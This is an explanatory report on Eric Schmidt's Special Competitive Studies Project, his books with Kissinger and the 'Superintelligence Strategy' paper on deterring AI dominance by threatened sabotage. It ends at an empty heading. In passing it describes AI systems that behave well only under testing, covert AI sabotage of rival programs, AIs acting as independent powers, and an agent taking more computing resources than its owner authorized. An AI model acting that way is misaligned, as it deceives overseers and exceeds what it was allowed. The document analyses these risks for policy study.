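# Eric Schmidt's AI Books, "Superintelligence Strategy" and the Special Competitive Studies Project

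## SCSP's agenda: winning the AI competition with China

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a US think tank that works on the country's technology competition with China. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded it in October 2021 and became its chair. He has also written two books on AI with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and a paper, "Superintelligence Strategy", with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

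SCSP's advice seems to conflict with "Superintelligence Strategy", which its chair, Schmidt, wrote with Hendrycks and Wang. SCSP's January 2025 memo to the incoming Trump administration, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, called for several government programs modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during World War II. AGI here means AI that matches people across most mental tasks, though definitions vary. In March 2025, Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang warned that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*. They expected rival states to use sabotage against any country that sought dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They drew on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear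 standoff in which neither side attacks because an attack would destroy both.

### From Google to SCSP

Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, according to the biography *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025). He began working on defense policy in 2016, when Defense Secretary Ash Carter asked him to serve on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. Two years later Congress asked him to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In SCSP's launch press release, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), Schmidt said both jobs had convinced him that the United States must organize and compete in new ways, and that its government cannot be a passive actor.

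SCSP is largely a continuation of the commission, which finished its work in October 2021. Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that the team behind the commission's 756-page report would carry on with Schmidt's backing. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive. SCSP's team page lists several more of the commission's staff, including its chief of staff and general counsel. SCSP has a broader remit than the commission, covering other technologies besides AI, and economic and social questions as well as national security.

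Four people with long careers in defense joined Schmidt on the board: Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who had led the commission with him; Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense for policy; Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security advisor; and Mac Thornberry, a Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Schmidt also provided money. At an SCSP event in May 2026, the moderator said he had "co-founded and endowed" the organization, according to Sozai's transcript, *Dr. Eric Schmidt*.

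He was still chair then. SCSP (2026) called him chair when it posted the video of the talk on May 13. A Chinese news item from late June, IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), calls him SCSP's former chair. But the item covers the same May talk and gives no date or announcement of a departure, so "former" seems more likely to be a mistake than a sign that he had left, though SCSP's statements from May can't rule out a departure in June.

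SCSP cites as its inspiration the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Kissinger led. Its purpose was to bring prominent thinkers together on the country's problems during the Cold War. SCSP credits the project with shaping the Eisenhower administration's policies and both parties' 1960 presidential campaigns, and hopes for similar influence. Kissinger endorsed SCSP at its launch, saying that the country stood at a similar historical moment and needed urgent action as well as analysis.

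### "Vision for Competitiveness" and the 2030 deadline

SCSP makes its general case in *Vision for Competitiveness*, a report of more than 70 pages published in May 2024. Schmidt and Bajraktari both signed its opening tribute to Kissinger. The report is modeled on NSC-68, the top-secret 1950 paper in which a committee led by Paul Nitze of the State Department argued for a US military buildup and for containing the Soviet Union. Nitze's committee wrote months after the first Soviet atomic test ended the American nuclear monopoly, and it described a world split between two irreconcilable ideologies. SCSP puts China in the Soviet Union's place, groups it with Russia, Iran and North Korea in what it calls an "Axis of Disruptors", and describes the competition as existential.

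SCSP also borrows the older paper's method of laying out courses of action and rejecting all but one. In the chapter SCSP's *What Does Winning Look Like?* there are three:

- The United States could continue on its present course. SCSP gives the first Trump and the Biden administrations credit for stronger alliances and for new spending on chips and infrastructure, but it points out that Russia invaded Ukraine anyway and that American deterrence has weakened in Asia and the Middle East as well.
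- It could withdraw from the world. SCSP expects the four rival states to fill the gap, and thinks Japan and South Korea might then want deterrents of their own.
- It could mobilize the technological, economic and military strength of the "free world". This is the course SCSP recommends.

NSC-68 had a fourth option, preventive war, which SCSP leaves out. SCSP also omits the option of a negotiated limit on the technology, so a reader who doubts its third option is left with drift or retreat.

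The strategy SCSP recommends relies mainly on technology. SCSP ranks "innovation power", the capacity to invent and adopt new technology, alongside military, diplomatic and economic power, and expects it to decide the contest. The first of the strategy's three pillars is therefore national research programs and funding for innovation. The second is military, intelligence and alliance reform, and the third is manufacturing and economic policy.

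SCSP treats 2030 almost as a deadline, calling success between 2025 and 2030 "critical". One reason is that the American lead in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does not guarantee a lasting advantage, since other countries also see what AGI could do for them and will try to reach it first. SCSP adds that China's economic and demographic troubles are unlikely to bring down the Communist Party and could make it more aggressive abroad. *The Special Competitive Studies Project*, a short SCSP description for the public, bases the 2025–2030 window on a cluster of new technologies, worsening rivalry with China and Russia, and a shrinking margin for error.

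These are reasons to hurry, but they don't really explain the choice of 2030. A reader could accept all of them and still think the decisive period will be 2028 or 2040. The best basis for the date is probably China's own target, since SCSP cites Beijing's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 in the AGI memo. In October 2026, SCSP's home page still described the years to 2030 as "the critical window for shaping the future".

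AGI was already part of SCSP's plan in May 2024. *Eric Schmidt’s blueprint for US technology strategy*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the report, includes a recommendation that the government identify and remove the obstacles between the United States and AGI. SCSP cited the Manhattan Project, the space race, the internet and the Covid vaccines as joint successes of government, universities and companies. It also wanted funding for work against misuse and misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. But it held that, because of the competition, the discussion of AGI should not "predominantly focus on the risks".

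The forum summary also compares SCSP's report with "Situational Awareness", the June 2024 essay series in which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project. The summary treats the report as a sign that Washington was already moving that way independently. That may be right, but the independence is hard to judge because SCSP's *Who We Are* lists Aschenbrenner among its current and former expert advisors.

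### The AGI memo's diagnosis

Eight months after the "Vision", SCSP applied the same argument to AGI alone in a memo whose web version is titled *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*. The memo lists no individual author. Bajraktari, SCSP's chief executive, wrote the cover letter for the whole series of memos, *Seizing the Tech Future*, and gave winning the AI competition as their one overarching goal. Schmidt chaired SCSP, but that is not enough to treat the memo's proposals as his personal position.

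SCSP does not define AGI in the memo but refers to a 2024 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, who grade AI systems on a scale from "emerging" to "superhuman". SCSP expects "the next level of AGI" during 2025, citing a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and an article by Bajraktari. Neither source is independent, because Altman's company is trying to build AGI and Bajraktari runs SCSP.

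SCSP then compares the two countries on three levels: their current AI, their national ambition for AGI, and the infrastructure they could build it on. The table gives SCSP's main figures from early 2025, many of which were already at least a year old.

| Level | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Private AI investment almost nine times China's in 2023; 897 new AI companies that year; most of the world's foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) over five years | DeepSeek's V3 model, reportedly better than OpenAI's GPT-4o |
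| National ambition | No named national AGI program; a $2 billion Pentagon research campaign from 2018 | Two Beijing institutes openly pursuing AGI; the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 |
| Infrastructure | About 4,439 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022; half of the world's hyperscale (very large) data centers; nearly half of global chip sales | About 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022; more than 3 million 5G base stations; well over $100 billion in state pledges to the chip industry since the mid-2010s |

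SCSP concludes that the United States leads for now in the performance of its best models, that China is better organized to pursue AGI, and that neither country clearly leads in infrastructure. The first conclusion looks sound for the time it was written. The United States was investing far more than China, and SCSP acknowledged DeepSeek's progress.

The second conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure. SCSP infers ambition from government goals and programs, a measure that suited an organization about to propose government programs. The United States was bound to do badly on it because American companies were doing the work. OpenAI and Google were pursuing AGI just as openly as the two institutes in Beijing, with far more money. A government program may still be worth having for security or public control, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a country is falling behind.

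The infrastructure figures also need care. Total electricity output is a rough guide to how much power a country can spare for data centers, since China's also has to supply about four times as many people as the United States has and a great deal of heavy industry. SCSP's claim that Chinese state support for chips is at least double the American federal figure relies on a report from 2020, two years before Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act with about $52 billion for the industry. Its count of data centers comes from 2021.

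Schmidt believes the American lead in models has since narrowed. In the talk that Sozai transcribed, he said that a year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind, but that it was within six months according to the latest analysis, in May 2026. He also said that the controls on chip exports to China, which he had helped promote, were beginning to fail. If he is right, SCSP was justified in calling the American lead insecure, but that does not show that Manhattan-style programs would have preserved it.

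### Moonshots, a committee and a bank

In its AGI memo, SCSP mainly recommends parallel "moonshots", national programs to acquire AGI systems and applications for national security. SCSP argues that AGI, unlike the space race or the supercomputer competition, is "not a pure hardware game", so the government can afford more than one program at a time. Running several different approaches at once would raise the odds that at least one succeeds.

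The second half of that argument is reasonable if nobody knows which approach will work. The first half seems weak to us now, and it fit poorly with SCSP's diagnosis, a third of which concerned chips, data centers and power. SCSP calls its plans affordable and "conservative" but gives no cost for any of them. In May 2026 Schmidt put the cost of a single one-gigawatt data center at around $50 billion.

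To get the programs moving, SCSP wanted the White House to set up a six-month steering committee. The precedent is the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, which brought well-known scientists and technologists into military research before the United States entered the Second World War and drove early work on radar and the atomic bomb. The new committee would have its own resources, report directly to the president, and move the government from the Biden administration's pilot programs to "multiple Manhattan-styled programs" with ambitious timelines. For the longer term, SCSP proposed a small team of strategists under the vice president to follow the related competitions in energy, networks, data centers and computing. The memo also includes plans for a government AGI cluster near Washington and for options to attack and defend AGI systems.

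SCSP uses "Manhattan-style" loosely, to mean public money, presidential backing and tight deadlines. It does not propose to merge the private AI companies into one secret project, and on nationalization it asks only that the government clarify who is responsible for what.

SCSP proposes new funding vehicles to cover the full cost of the Manhattan-like programs and of AI for civilian agencies. Over a longer period, a national infrastructure bank would offer low-interest loans, loan guarantees and equity investments for large AGI projects. SCSP hopes this would attract private capital and reduce reliance on the federal budget. Its models are the Export-Import Bank (which finances American exports), the government's Development Finance Corporation (which invests abroad) and sovereign wealth funds.

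Companies that build AI infrastructure could benefit from such a bank, and Schmidt said in the May 2026 talk that he had started a data center business. In a 2023 disclosure to the U.S. House of Representatives, he reported numerous investments and roles at technology companies, including SandboxAQ and Rebellion Defense, as well as his directorship of SCSP. None of this shows that his holdings influenced the memo, but it is a reason to want a more detailed case for public finance than SCSP gave.

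### What winning means, and why arriving first should matter

In the AGI memo, winning means dominance. SCSP describes its objective as US "domination of the AGI Presidency", apparently the presidential term in which AGI arrives, and promises that the right organization and funding can "secure dominance for the next century". It doesn't specify what capability, or what margin over China, would count as winning. The memo's multiple levels of AGI make winning harder to define, since reaching any one of them could count even if the next had not been reached.

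The "Vision" describes defeat and victory more fully. In SCSP's account, defeat is a world in which China captures the trillions of dollars that new technologies will generate, authoritarianism spreads, and the US military loses its technological edge. In victory, democracies are the most prosperous countries, their supply chains are secure, and their technology deters attack. SCSP considers winning the technology competition necessary for victory, but these outcomes would take decades and depend on much besides AI. The memo reduces them to a contest over who leads in AGI.

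SCSP uses a historical analogy to support its claim that arriving first matters. It argues that the United States led the machine age, electrification and digitization, and must also lead AGI, the next technology of that kind. SCSP credits the machine age and electrification with the first Industrial Revolution, but that revolution began in Britain with steam and textiles, well before electrification. The United States industrialized later and overtook Britain. This history supports building and adopting a technology on a large scale and, if anything, is evidence against the importance of being first.

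The atomic bomb is a better precedent for a race, but not an encouraging one, since by SCSP's own account the American monopoly lasted four years. SCSP also concedes in the "Vision" that the United States fell behind in 5G, electric vehicle batteries, hypersonic missiles and commercial drones, but says these losses have not necessarily made it a permanent follower.

SCSP's memo does not make a stronger argument, that if AGI could take over AI research and speed it up, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could close it. Without that argument, AGI looks like electricity or computing, where the gains went to the countries that used the technology widely, and SCSP counts adoption among China's strengths. SCSP's later work has moved toward adoption. In October 2026 it published "The Open Frontier", on how the United States can win the "AI Diffusion Race".

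## The books with Kissinger: The Age of AI and Genesis

The two books Schmidt wrote with Kissinger focus much more on whether people will still understand and control what they have built than on whether the United States will beat China. Kissinger came to the subject first, in "How the Enlightenment Ends", a 2018 essay in The Atlantic warning that machines might replace human judgment with decisions nobody could follow. He developed the idea in *The Age of AI* (2021) with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He wrote *Genesis* with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, and it came out in 2024, a year after his death.

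### Results that people cannot explain

*The Age of AI* mainly argues that AI reaches useful results in ways people cannot follow. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a chess program built by Google's DeepMind in 2017. Older programs relied on the knowledge of grandmasters, and if one of them sacrificed pieces too freely, its programmers could adjust a few coefficients, as Marc Rotenberg explains in Issues in Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo’s Telescope*. AlphaZero started from the rules alone. It played against itself, adjusted its evaluation of positions according to which side won, and developed its own style, which beat the leading program of the day. Its programmers can read the numbers inside the system, but these don't provide a reason for a move that a player could learn or dispute.

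*The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, which the three authors wrote for The Wall Street Journal when the book appeared, adds a scientific case. In 2020 MIT researchers used AI to find halicin, a new antibiotic, by modeling millions of compounds in days. The researchers said that finding it by traditional experiment would have been "prohibitively expensive", which the essay wrongly treats as meaning impossible. The chess and halicin examples are also weakened by the fact that people could check the results, even though they could not follow how the AI reached them. Anyone can see who won a chess game, and a laboratory can test whether a compound kills bacteria. The three authors also ask whether a commander should heed an AI that recommends a military action likely to cost lives. Their argument is stronger there because nobody can check the result in advance.

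*The Age of AI* argues that people since the Enlightenment have treated their own reason as the primary means of explaining the world, and that AI ends that primacy because it can detect aspects of reality that people miss. The book rejects both deferring to AI and resisting it, and wants people to shape it with human values. To that end, the book proposes a US government commission that would bring in experts from medicine, philosophy, history and other fields.

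ChatGPT gave them a better example than AlphaZero. *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023, argued that complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". They had asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the other five were convincing inventions. AlphaZero's wins are real whether or not anyone understands them, but a fluent answer may be false, and a reader who has grown used to trusting the machine may not notice. They wanted schools and professions to train people to question AI's answers.

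### Why AI is harder to deter than nuclear weapons

*The Age of AI* begins its security argument by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Gizmodo reported that the book describes deterrence and disarmament as the two main ways of avoiding nuclear catastrophe, and argues that both rely on predicting what the other side will do. The two sides in the Cold War had some basis for prediction, which Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, attributes to direct contact between leaders and the openness that came with arms control talks.

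AI makes prediction harder. Inspectors can count missiles, but an AI model is software, which a state can copy or hide. Its purpose is hard to verify too, because, as Gardels points out, the machine learning that guides a car to a holiday destination also enables automated strikes. Deterrence depends on knowing who attacked, and the source of an AI-assisted cyberattack may be unknown. A government that cannot foresee how its own system will act in battle can hardly reassure a rival. The authors' argument about reason therefore bears on their argument about war, because an unexplained move by an AI is interesting in chess but could start a war in a crisis.

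Their remedies are mostly diplomatic. They want leaders of rival states to talk regularly about the wars they hope to avoid, to explain their doctrines and limits to one another, and to allow more time to make decisions in a crisis. In *Book Review*, written for the US Army War College, Glenn (2023) lists the need for international agreements among the book's primary themes. Kissinger was blunter about the United States and China in an interview for the Financial Times column *US and China must heed Kissinger’s stark warnings*, saying that to expect wise decisions without dialogue was "an act of faith in the future that I don't accept".

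These requests are modest, which is part of their merit, because a government can lengthen its decision time without opening its laboratories to inspectors. But a rival would have to take much of it on trust, which, judging by the authors' own account, would probably be scarce.

### What critics made of *The Age of AI*

Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman attacked the book's politics in The American Prospect (2021). They objected mainly to its insistence that AI is inevitable. They argued that the public can still choose whether to adopt AI, and that denying this choice serves the companies that profit from it. They noted that most of the book's examples came from Google, its parent company or firms it had bought, while its example from Microsoft was the racist chatbot Tay. They also found almost nothing on labor or AI's harm to the climate. They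 saw the book as a companion to the 2021 report of Schmidt's national commission, which recommended $40 billion of federal investment in AI. They called SCSP a "shadow lobbying organization" for the industry.

The point about examples is fair, though halicin came from MIT and the book also covers GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The authors partly concede the charge about inevitability, since they end their 2021 essay by saying that AI's advance is inevitable but its destination is not. The lobbying charge applies more to the commission's spending proposals than to the book, whose authors also wanted rival powers to restrain themselves.

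Rotenberg's objection seems harder to answer because it concerns the book's main claim rather than its authors' motives. He thinks the book gives up on explanation too easily and would have people accept being refused credit or a job interview without a reason. The Age of AI proposes licensing AI systems for proficiency, but a system might behave well only during testing, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. He also thought Kissinger was more alert to the dangers in his 2018 essay than in the book. Rotenberg's reading is harsher than the authors' 2023 essay would support, since that essay urges people to challenge AI's answers. The essay does not respond to reviewers by name, but it partly addresses Whittaker and Suchman's concern about concentrated power by warning that the most effective machines might stay in the hands of a small group at home and a few superpowers abroad.

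The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) called *The Age of AI* "fascinating", but Sutherlin (2023), reviewing it for *Joint Force Quarterly*, found its account "nebulous" and poorly researched.

### *Genesis* and superhuman AI

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, turned Kissinger's attention to AI that might surpass people at almost everything. Schmidt has said that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, let Kissinger try one of its models. According to Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Kissinger asked it to design a new religion that would spread rapidly, and its detailed plan convinced him of the technology's power.

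*Genesis* compares humanity's position with that of the Aztecs when the Spanish arrived in 1519. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) retells the story. The book says people should prepare for a time when humans are no longer "the only or even the principal actors on our planet". It also says it would be better if no AGI surpassing human intellect emerged unless its makers had properly aligned it with humanity, The Washington Times (2024) reported from an advance copy.

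They expect several superior AIs, not one supreme AI, and hope these might balance one another better than human diplomats could. Losey quotes their belief that "some of the risks of AI can be managed successfully only by AI itself". Yet they also warn against relying on machines to tame themselves. Both positions can be right only if people first align the AIs that will manage the risks, and the authors acknowledge that nobody has an instruction manual for building AI safely.

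### The race, and sabotage between rivals

In *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs article that shares passages with *Genesis*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) set out their fears about a race. They describe a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe. They argue that whoever first had superintelligence might want to stop anyone else from getting it. Each state would suspect its rival of planning this, and neither could see how far the other had come.

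Secrecy makes this worse. Laboratories might stop publishing, or publish misleading research to disguise their progress. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov worked out that the United States was building an atomic bomb because American and British papers on fission had stopped appearing. An AI program would be harder to assess, since a larger model is not always better and a sudden breakthrough could put a trailing competitor ahead. The authors expect frightened governments to put speed and secrecy ahead of safety.

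The Foreign Affairs article does discuss sabotage: "Short of war, a superintelligent AI could subvert, undermine, and block a competing program." Its precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm uncovered in 2010 that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. An AI agent could do similar damage while hiding its presence, or flood a rival country with disinformation to turn its public against AI. *Genesis* includes the idea too, since Publishers Weekly mentions the book's warning about AI-strengthened computer viruses.

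But this is sabotage by a state that already has superintelligence and wants to keep others from getting it. The authors treat it as a danger of the race. It also could not deter anyone, because it is covert, and a government that does not know who is wrecking its program, or even that someone is, has no threat to respond to. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written to introduce "Superintelligence Strategy", the threat comes instead from rivals who fear a state on the verge of superintelligence. The Foreign Affairs article contains the motive for preemption, since each side fears that the other will shut it out, but does not recommend acting on it.

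### Possible outcomes for world order

The authors do not assume that states will remain in charge. In the article they sketch four broad possibilities:

- States keep control of AI. One of them might dominate the rest, or several might settle into a new balance of power.
- The companies that own AI gather economic, military and political power, form alliances and take over functions of government.
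- Open-source AI spreads to small groups that can provide for and defend themselves, and religion perhaps comes to matter more than citizenship.
- AI systems become nearly independent political and military actors. The old balance of power, which rested on rough equality among human players, then gives way to something far less predictable.

They give no probabilities, which makes the list hard to use for planning. Still, only the first possibility has a national winner in the ordinary sense, and that matters for a race. If American companies or AI systems held the real power, a US lead over China would not mean that the US government was in control.

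*Genesis* includes two proposals for cooperation, which Reiss (2025) describes in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*. A supranational body could license AI production facilities and regulate their operation, or the United States and China could agree on a protocol for managing the dangers together. The second proposal continues a case that Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison made in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, shortly before Kissinger's death.

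Reiss doubts that either would be enough. He asks how the body would punish violators, and whether it would have to share AI with governments that would use it to suppress dissent. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed, other states might refuse to accept a permanently lower rank. The authors themselves give humanity a decade "at most" and say that a balance among competing states would take "a Herculean effort".

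### Should people adapt to AI?

In its chapter on strategy, *Genesis* asks, "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" It considers brain implants and genetic changes that would help people keep up with AI, but judges extreme redesign of humans "generally undesirable" because it could split the species into lineages with very unequal power and leave people dependent on machines for their own thinking. The book instead proposes that engineers make AI more human by teaching it about human nature and values.

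*Genesis* argues that no culture should dictate morality to another, so machines would learn different legal, moral and religious rules in each country and ideally for each user. This is a reasonable answer to cultural disagreement but a weak safeguard against the race, because an AI that faithfully followed its own government's rules could still sabotage another government's program.

### What critics made of *Genesis*

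The most damaging complaint about *Genesis* is that it is vague. In his *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, McCluskey says it is hard to tell whether the book treats human extinction as worse than the end of democracy. That is a serious gap in a book about strategy, since a government has to know which danger to accept to avoid the other. He also finds its account of current AI out of date, partly because the book came out a year after Kissinger's death. *Genesis* predicts a phase when machine intelligence will resemble that of animals, but McCluskey thinks the best systems had already passed that phase by about 2022. He still considers the book somewhat important, because he expects Kissinger's name to lead some political and military leaders to take AI's risks more seriously.

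The *New York Journal of Books* reviewer of *Genesis* also complained that deference to Kissinger sometimes blunted the argument. Schmidt returned to the book in a November 2025 TIME essay, *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*. He did not answer reviewers, but he was more specific. In his example, a business owner leaves an AI agent running overnight to improve a supply chain, and by morning it has taken far more computing resources than the owner authorized. He also wrote that AI has no mechanism comparable to the export limits on enriched uranium and plutonium.

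### Which ideas reached SCSP's agenda

Like the books, SCSP argues that AI will change the balance of power and often reasons from the Cold War. It also shares the fear of coming second, but *Genesis* treats that fear as a cause of recklessness, while SCSP treats it as a reason to hurry. Both SCSP and the books want experts brought into government. *The Age of AI* proposed a commission to consider what AI means for human life, while SCSP's AGI memo proposed a committee to start Manhattan-style programs.

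SCSP left out more of the books than it used, including the negotiated limits that both favor in some form. *Genesis* warns that an advantage in AI "as ordinarily calculated may be illusory", but SCSP's comparison of the two countries does not reflect this doubt. SCSP also omitted the book's preference for no superhuman AGI over a misaligned one, which would fit poorly in a memo about reaching AGI first.

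Part of the difference comes from the audience. SCSP advises one government on how to compete, and Schmidt has written in that vein under his own name. In 2024 he and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the United States was not ready for AI warfare. A person can consistently believe that a race is dangerous and that losing it would be worse, but someone who believes both has reason to pursue talks alongside the research programs. At Harvard on November 18, 2024, the day before *Genesis* came out, Schmidt and Allison stressed both the race with China and the need for cooperation modeled on Cold War nuclear agreements, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. Two months later, SCSP's AGI memo concentrated on the race.

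## "Superintelligence Strategy": deterrence by threat of sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same fear as Schmidt's books with Kissinger, that one state will reach superintelligence first and shut everyone else out. They argue that the other states would act before that happened, leading to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which no state tries to dominate the others through AI because it expects them to sabotage the attempt.

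### Why states would threaten sabotage

A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence is in danger whether or not the rival can control the system. If the rival keeps control, it could gain a strategic monopoly, or complete and lasting dominance. Superhuman scientists and engineers might design new weapons for it, perhaps including missile defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. If the rival loses control, the system could threaten every country, including the one that built it. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the Aztec comparison in *Genesis* to states whose rival alone has superintelligence. The rival's good intentions would offer little reassurance, since nobody could hold it to them afterward.

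*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that AI projects are easier to sabotage than to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give several reasons in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics that Schmidt and Wang did not co-write. Leading models need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centers so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and security at most AI companies is lax. A state with a strong motive for sabotage and the means to carry it out will threaten it. If the rival believes the threat, a bid for strategic monopoly is no longer worthwhile, because the rival would spend a fortune on a project that others would wreck.

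The claim about the danger seems less well supported than the claim about vulnerability. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that states can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might leave dozens of warheads working. A country with dozens of working warheads would be much weaker than its rival but still very dangerous to attack, and it might prefer that position to starting a war.

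### Intelligence recursion

A strategic monopoly is a near-term worry only if a small lead in AI can become a huge one. Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that it can, partly because the United States and China are probably only months apart.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that this is possible because of intelligence recursion, its term for fully automated AI research in which AI systems design their successors. It gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Together, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. Progress would not be a million times faster, because experiments also need chips and time to run, but even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that pace, a country that started a recursion six months before its rival would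 make about five years' worth of progress before the rival began.

SCSP's AGI memo left out this argument for arriving first. A recursion is also when people might most easily lose control, since AI systems would be designing their successors faster than anyone could check the results. "Superintelligence Strategy" therefore singles it out as an activity to deter.

The tenfold figure is an illustration, though. If a shortage of chips held the speedup to twofold, the same six months would yield only a year's progress, and a rival might catch up by copying or theft.

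### The ladder, and how to keep states from climbing it

"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the threatened sabotage in steps, which it calls an escalation ladder. A state would begin by spying on the rival project to learn how far it had come. It could then move to covert sabotage, and after that to open cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centers are a last resort, and beyond them lie wider hostilities unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side a warning and some time to negotiate.

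Left to itself, this could go badly wrong, with nervous governments attacking on poor information. The authors propose several measures to make it more stable:

- States should make clear what they would sabotage. A recursion would qualify, while a data center that only runs consumer services would not.
- Companies should build large data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.
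- Rivals should be able to inspect one another's projects, eventually with the help of AI systems that check what a data center is doing.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends that states avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for dominance. MAIM requires each side to remain vulnerable, so governments would have to accept that rivals could sabotage some of the most expensive facilities their companies own.

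### Nonproliferation and the intended end

Deterrence works on governments, which have a great deal to lose. It does not work well on a terrorist group that wants help making a virus. The authors therefore add a nonproliferation policy, modeled on the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would keep track of advanced AI chips, companies would protect their models from theft, and safeguards in the models would block dangerous requests. (The strategy's remaining part, competitiveness, concerns a country's own economic and military strength.)

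Chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical objects. A competitor can partly copy a model's abilities without stealing it by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US agencies had accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of distilling leading American models.

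"Superintelligence Strategy" expresses the hope that states will eventually undertake a recursion together, slowly and under joint supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. MAIM is meant to allow time for this, not to prevent superintelligence forever. Hendrycks and Khoja say it has to hold only for "some years", until states can move to a verifiable arrangement. They expect the threat of sabotage to push governments toward inspections, since a government that allows them is less likely to be attacked. But a government that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide its best work, and they do not show which motive would be stronger.

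### A forecast and a recommendation

The paper mixes the claim that MAIM already exists or soon will, because of what states want and can do, with the claim that states should maintain it and make it safer. Delaney calls these descriptive and normative MAIM. A reader can accept either without the other. Someone might expect states to sabotage one another's projects and think this a disaster, or might like the idea of mutual restraint but doubt that any government will risk a war for it.

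*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. The abstract says that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but the paper's answers to common questions say only that it may soon exist. The essay in TIME also says "may soon", and adds that its authors expect MAIM to become the default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible policies, is more cautious still. It includes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime that may be a default, but expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely or stable it would be.

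Delaney has estimated the probability of the forecast, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgment, but they show how a forecast can be fairly unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

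He does not give a number for the recommendation, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to make superintelligence safe without a slowdown, and how much worse a future dominated by one country would be than a shared one.

### Whether rivals can see enough

To stop a rival in time, a state has to know how close the rival is to superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would often get this wrong. They can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter as much. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had built with much less infrastructure than its American competitors used. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and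 attack needlessly. It might also miss a real breakthrough until it was too late. Spying would reduce both errors, but it would also give each side a chance to steal the other's methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame this risk on the race for superintelligence rather than on MAIM. They argue that frightened states would misjudge one another even without MAIM, and would then have no agreed steps or inspections to slow them down. They also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond.

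This reply is a reasonable defense of the recommendation, since inspections would help in almost any race. It does little to support the claim that MAIM already exists, because no such inspections are in place. It also leaves out a danger specific to MAIM. If governments come to see sabotage as a normal response to a rival's progress, a misreading that might otherwise have led to a diplomatic protest could lead to an attack.

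### Where the red lines are

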